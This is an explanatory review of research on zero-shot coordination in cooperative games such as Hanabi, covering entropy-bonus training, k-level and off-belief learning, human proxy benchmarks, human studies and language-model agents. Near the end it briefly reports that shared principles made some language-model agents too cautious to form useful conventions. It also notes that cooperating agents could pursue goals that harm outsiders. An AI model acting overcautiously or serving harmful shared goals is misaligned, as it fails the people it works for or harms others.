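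In two-player Hanabi, raising the coefficient α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 ± 1.89 to 24.45 ± 0.02, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28. Four new agents were trained at 0.05 after a range of coefficients had been tried, so the result does not come from picking lucky runs. Agents trained with different coefficients also played well together if the coefficients were high enough and close to each other, so designers would not have to agree on an exact value.

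This method does not need a list of symmetries, a sequence of levels or a simulator that can start from imagined positions. It also takes less computing time than off-belief learning. Training one two-player agent took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, while training six levels of off-belief learning took more than 240.

Forkel and colleagues also proved that every finite cooperative game of this kind has a threshold α′. If α is above it, separate runs converge to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetrical options alike. This happens because the bonus favours equal probabilities, and a large enough bonus removes the separate local maxima that different runs might otherwise reach. In the three-action game, where A and B are interchangeable and C is safe, the threshold is between 1.0 and 1.2.

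The proof assumes idealised training, with a separate set of adjustable probabilities for every history a player could observe, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Hanabi has far too many histories to give each its own probabilities, so a neural network has to generalise across them. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to noisy gradients and steps of ordinary size, but the authors found a mistake in the proof and now offer the extension as a conjecture.

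The form of the entropy bonus also matters. The theorem covers a bonus that makes agents' choices more random in their current situation. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a related method, also rewards agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues add a second round to the three-action game, which players reach only by matching on A or on B and which offers ten meaningless options. Maximum entropy training then encourages agents to commit to either A or B, the kind of arbitrary choice the bonus was supposed to prevent.

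Even when all runs converge to the same policy, that policy may be poor. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where revealing loses 8 points and Bob's leaving earns 1, the best policy without a lamp code is to reveal, which scores 2 points. At a coefficient high enough to prevent lamp codes, Alice leaves for 1 point because Bob acts too randomly during training. If his mistakes are wrong guesses, he has to be right more than 95% of the time before revealing scores more than leaving. Off-belief learning at a low temperature should still find the better policy, since its beliefs about the past do not depend on random play in the future.

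Other-play does better in another of their examples. Two players earn 3 if they both choose A or both choose B, and 2 if they both choose C. High-entropy training gives A and B equal probability and C less, so its agents choose between A and B at random and average 1.5. Other-play chooses C and earns 2. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only at entropy coefficients so high that the agents hardly learned to play.

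### What this implies for the entropy explanation

Cui and colleagues attributed the success of synchronous training to the greater randomness of a partner that is still learning. High-entropy training offers some support for that idea, though the connection is an inference and not a finding of either paper. Forkel and colleagues changed only the amount of randomness in training, and cross-play scores in the same game rose by nine points. Cui and colleagues made no such comparison. The cat-and-dog calculation also shows how a partner's random moves can give an agent practice it would otherwise lack.

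An entropy bonus, however, keeps every policy random until training ends, while in synchronous training the variety comes mainly from a succession of different partners and shrinks as those partners' policies stabilize. Nobody has measured whether this variety is ever large enough to have the same effect as a high entropy coefficient, and the theorem does not cover an entropy bonus that decays during training.

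High-entropy training also weakens the case for the ladder itself. If ordinary self-play with enough randomness reaches 24.45, the levels may not be needed to get compatible agents in Hanabi. To separate the effect of randomness from that of a changing partner, one could train a sequential ladder in which each finished level keeps some randomness when it serves as a partner. If the overfitting disappeared, randomness would be enough to explain the advantage of synchronous training; otherwise, the changing partner would have to contribute as well.

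## What the work shows about cooperation with people and other AI agents

Cui and colleagues call zero-shot coordination a "stepping stone" towards cooperation between people and AI, because it should reveal the general principles behind coordination. They accept that training on records of human play is promising when enough records exist, but think it leaves those principles unexplained. For their argument to hold, agents that differ only in their random seed must be a fair substitute for agents from different developers, and agents that cooperate well with each other must also cooperate well with people. Researchers have since tested both assumptions, though mostly with methods other than k-level training.

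### From random seeds to separate developers

Zero-shot coordination is meant for designers who each write their own program, but Cui and colleagues tested agents that came from a single program and differed only in their random seed. This is still common practice. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) also vary only the seed in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. A second developer's program would differ in many small choices that papers often leave out, such as how to set the network's starting weights.

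Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such choices matter. They trained other-play agents for the game Yokai with 22 versions of the code, running each with eight seeds. The versions differed in network type, learning-rate schedule, starting weights and other details. Half of them produced agents that played poorly even with their own training partners, so the researchers set those versions aside. In the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error.

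This result supports using different random seeds as a substitute for independent implementations, but one team wrote every version, so the test leaves out the misunderstandings that can arise when strangers work from the same published description. It also covers only one method in one game.

K-level training leaves developers more to decide, including the number of levels and how often each level fetches its partner's latest weights. Two teams got very different results from sequential training, which shows that implementation affects what the levels learn. However, if two developers stopped one level apart, their agents would probably still play together just as well, since synchronous level 5 agents scored slightly higher with level 4 agents from other runs than with one another.

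The developers would also have to agree on the algorithm. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, paired many kinds of Hanabi agents with one another. Off-belief level 4 averaged 23.93 points with separately trained agents of its own method, but only 13.54 with agents built by other methods. Weak partners explain part of the drop, since the pool included a bot that plays at random. But other-play scored lower than off-belief level 4 with agents of its own method (23.00) and higher with the rest of the pool (16.40). A method that ranks higher when paired with its own agents may therefore rank lower when paired with agents built by other methods.

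### Artificial human partners

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use human proxies instead. One such proxy, Clone Bot, only imitates recorded moves, and agents like it tend to fail in positions the records don't cover.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built sturdier proxies for a public benchmark. They started with 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players follow a published collection of conventions. A network first learned to predict the players' moves. The researchers then improved it through self-play while penalising it for departing from the imitated play. This second stage minimized

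(1 − λ) · L + λ · D(clone, proxy),

where L is the usual self-play training loss, D measures how far the proxy's move probabilities have drifted from the clone's, and λ sets the balance between them.

The two clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games when they played with themselves, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1%. The proxies still predicted 63% of human moves in games kept out of training, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones. They also gave hints about as often as the human players and had about as much information on the cards they played.

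Each agent entered in the challenge plays 1,000 games with the proxies through a web interface. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies private so that nobody can train with them, and have released only 1,858 of the two-player games. The table gives their first two-player results.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to cloned humans | 19.41 | 20 |
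| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions explained | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone trained on the released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| *Human proxies with themselves* | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies' own score without using human data, which is good evidence for the stepping-stone argument. Other-play scores two points below off-belief learning in cross-play among agents trained with the same method, but seven points below it with these proxies, which is evidence against relying on cross-play alone. Other-play's median score is far above its mean, which suggests that it usually plays well but loses all its lives in a large minority of games.

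Fictitious co-play is relevant to why synchronous training works. It trains an agent with 144 partners, which are self-play agents and saved earlier versions of them. The partners are varied, but they come from self-play and have arbitrary conventions of their own. The method scored 14.01 in a single training run, which is only weak evidence that varied partners are not enough.

Human data is still valuable when there is enough of it. A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset scored 22.59, compared with 19.41 when the clone was trained on only the released games. The clone of the released games was the best of the entrants at predicting human moves but the worst at playing with the proxies, so imitating people well is a different skill from cooperating with them.

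The published results do not include k-level agents. SyKLRBR and off-belief learning had similar scores with Clone Bot, so SyKLRBR might also do well here. But off-belief learning scores five points more with the new proxies than it did with Clone Bot, so results depend heavily on the choice of proxy. DeepSeek-R1, a language model not specially trained for Hanabi, played only 100 games. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the proxies still need testing in games with people.

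### Games with real people

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with other-play and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. Three people scored 24 in a game with other-play, and all three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Experienced players rated other-play much lower than novices did.

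In the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, while other-play again did badly. Among the learned agents, the correlation between an agent's same-method cross-play score and its ratings was 0.234, so that score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings. Scores with agents of other methods did not correlate significantly with the ratings once the researchers left out the random bot.

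These correlations are low partly because people disagree about the same agent, which no measurement of the agent alone could predict. Even the scores people achieved with an agent correlated only weakly with their ratings of it (0.203). Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered. Participants could press a button when their partner made a questionable move, and in 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent should have known the card was unplayable.

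The partner's experience may matter too. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), AI agents generally worked better with non-experts, while experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. Each group played few games, so this is only a trend. None of these three studies tested k-level agents, and how well those agents play with people remains unknown.

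### Conventions the agents don't learn

Proxy scores and ratings don't reveal which human conventions an agent has failed to learn. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposed a more direct measure, the convention gap. It is the failure rate calculated from the hints' literal content and the visible cards, minus the actual failure rate.

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. If eight unseen cards fit the hints and three of them are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s), the literal chance of failure is 5/8. If players make many such plays and fail less often than that, their gap is positive.

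The gap was about 26 percentage points when people played with each other, but only 16.4 when they played with three rule-based AI agents. People took similar risks with all three agents, choosing plays with a literal failure chance of 38–41%. These plays failed 34.4% of the time with the agent that gave hints without reasoning about intent, but only 14.4% with one of the two agents that did reason about it. People seem to expect a hint to have a purpose, so an agent that gives hints only for their literal content may mislead them.

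Fukushima and Puphal used the same measure to compare human players with the levels of off-belief learning. The gap rose from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5, which is still smaller than the human gap. Most of level 5's gap comes from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. For these plays, level 5 and people have almost the same gap, at 40.3 and 40.9 points. This shared habit may help explain why off-belief learning does well with proxies based on games from the same website. SyKLRBR does worse with Color Bot, so it may fit those players less well.

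The remaining difference is concentrated in hints about one card that prompt the player to play another. For colour hints of this kind, the gap is 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. People made 193 of these plays with a card that had never received a hint. Their literal chance of failure averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% of them failed. The pattern matches the "finesse", a convention that the website's community teaches. Level 5 seldom makes such plays.

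More levels may not close this gap. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning has trouble with the finesse because it interprets each hint as if it came from a fixed earlier policy. K-level training would probably have trouble for a related reason. Level 1 interprets hints literally, so level 2 gains little by hinting at one card to get another played. Level 3 then has no such signal to learn from, and level 4 has no partner that would respond to one. A finesse helps only if both players adopt it, but each level changes only one player's policy. Fukushima and Puphal did not test k-level agents, so this is a prediction.

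### Language-model agents

Agents based on language models that have not trained together face the same problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested such agents on nine small games. Some agents received a description of the game and chose their moves one at a time, while others wrote a complete strategy as a computer program. The researchers told both kinds of agent that they would play with independently developed partners.

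In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can earn a safe 5 points by revealing the animal, but most of the models that chose moves directly used the lamp to signal it instead. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option. Newer models did not consistently improve, and GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

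GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time with an unspecified partner. When told that its partner was a copy of itself, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so even a copy could learn nothing from the signal. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. The agents that wrote programs also did much worse with separately written programs than with their own.

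Unlike k-level agents, language models can use labels to coordinate. In one game, program-writing agents independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, and scored almost perfectly where earlier methods get a safe but lower reward. Labels can also cause confusion. When one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the others and another had a big red arrow on it, some models chose the lever with the higher reward and others chose the one with the arrow.

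Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short set of shared principles for avoiding any signal they could swap for an equivalent one and any division of roles they could reverse. The agents that chose moves directly now consistently revealed the animal, and failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. The principles helped the program-writing agents in only two games. They also made some agents too cautious to form a useful convention during play.

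The shared text has the same function as the random player in k-level training, since developers can agree on it without knowing the game. Hayler and colleagues did not test instructions to reason in levels, although two steps of such reasoning would also lead Alice to reveal the animal.

### What a shared reward leaves out

In Hanabi and the games that Hayler and colleagues used, all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains from a misleading hint and the only difficulty is finding compatible strategies. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda by Allan Dafoe and others, also covers situations where interests partly conflict. It treats understanding, communication, credible commitments and institutions as necessary for cooperation. K-level training in Hanabi addresses only understanding and communication.

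Compatible strategies are not enough when interests conflict. In a simple example, two agents share a resource, and each can hold back or take more. They earn 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both take more. If only one takes more, it earns 4 and the other gets nothing. With a random partner, taking more earns 2.5 on average and holding back earns 1.5, so level 1 takes more. Taking more is also the best response to a partner that does the same, so every higher level does it too. Agents from separate runs would all play this way, so their cross-play score would equal their self-play score, but they would earn 1 each instead of 3.

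A shared reward also leaves out everyone outside the team. Agents can share a goal that harms other people, although Cui and colleagues write that fully cooperative settings are "clearly targeting benevolent applications". Siu and colleagues (2025) warn that someone could develop better collaborative agents for malicious purposes.
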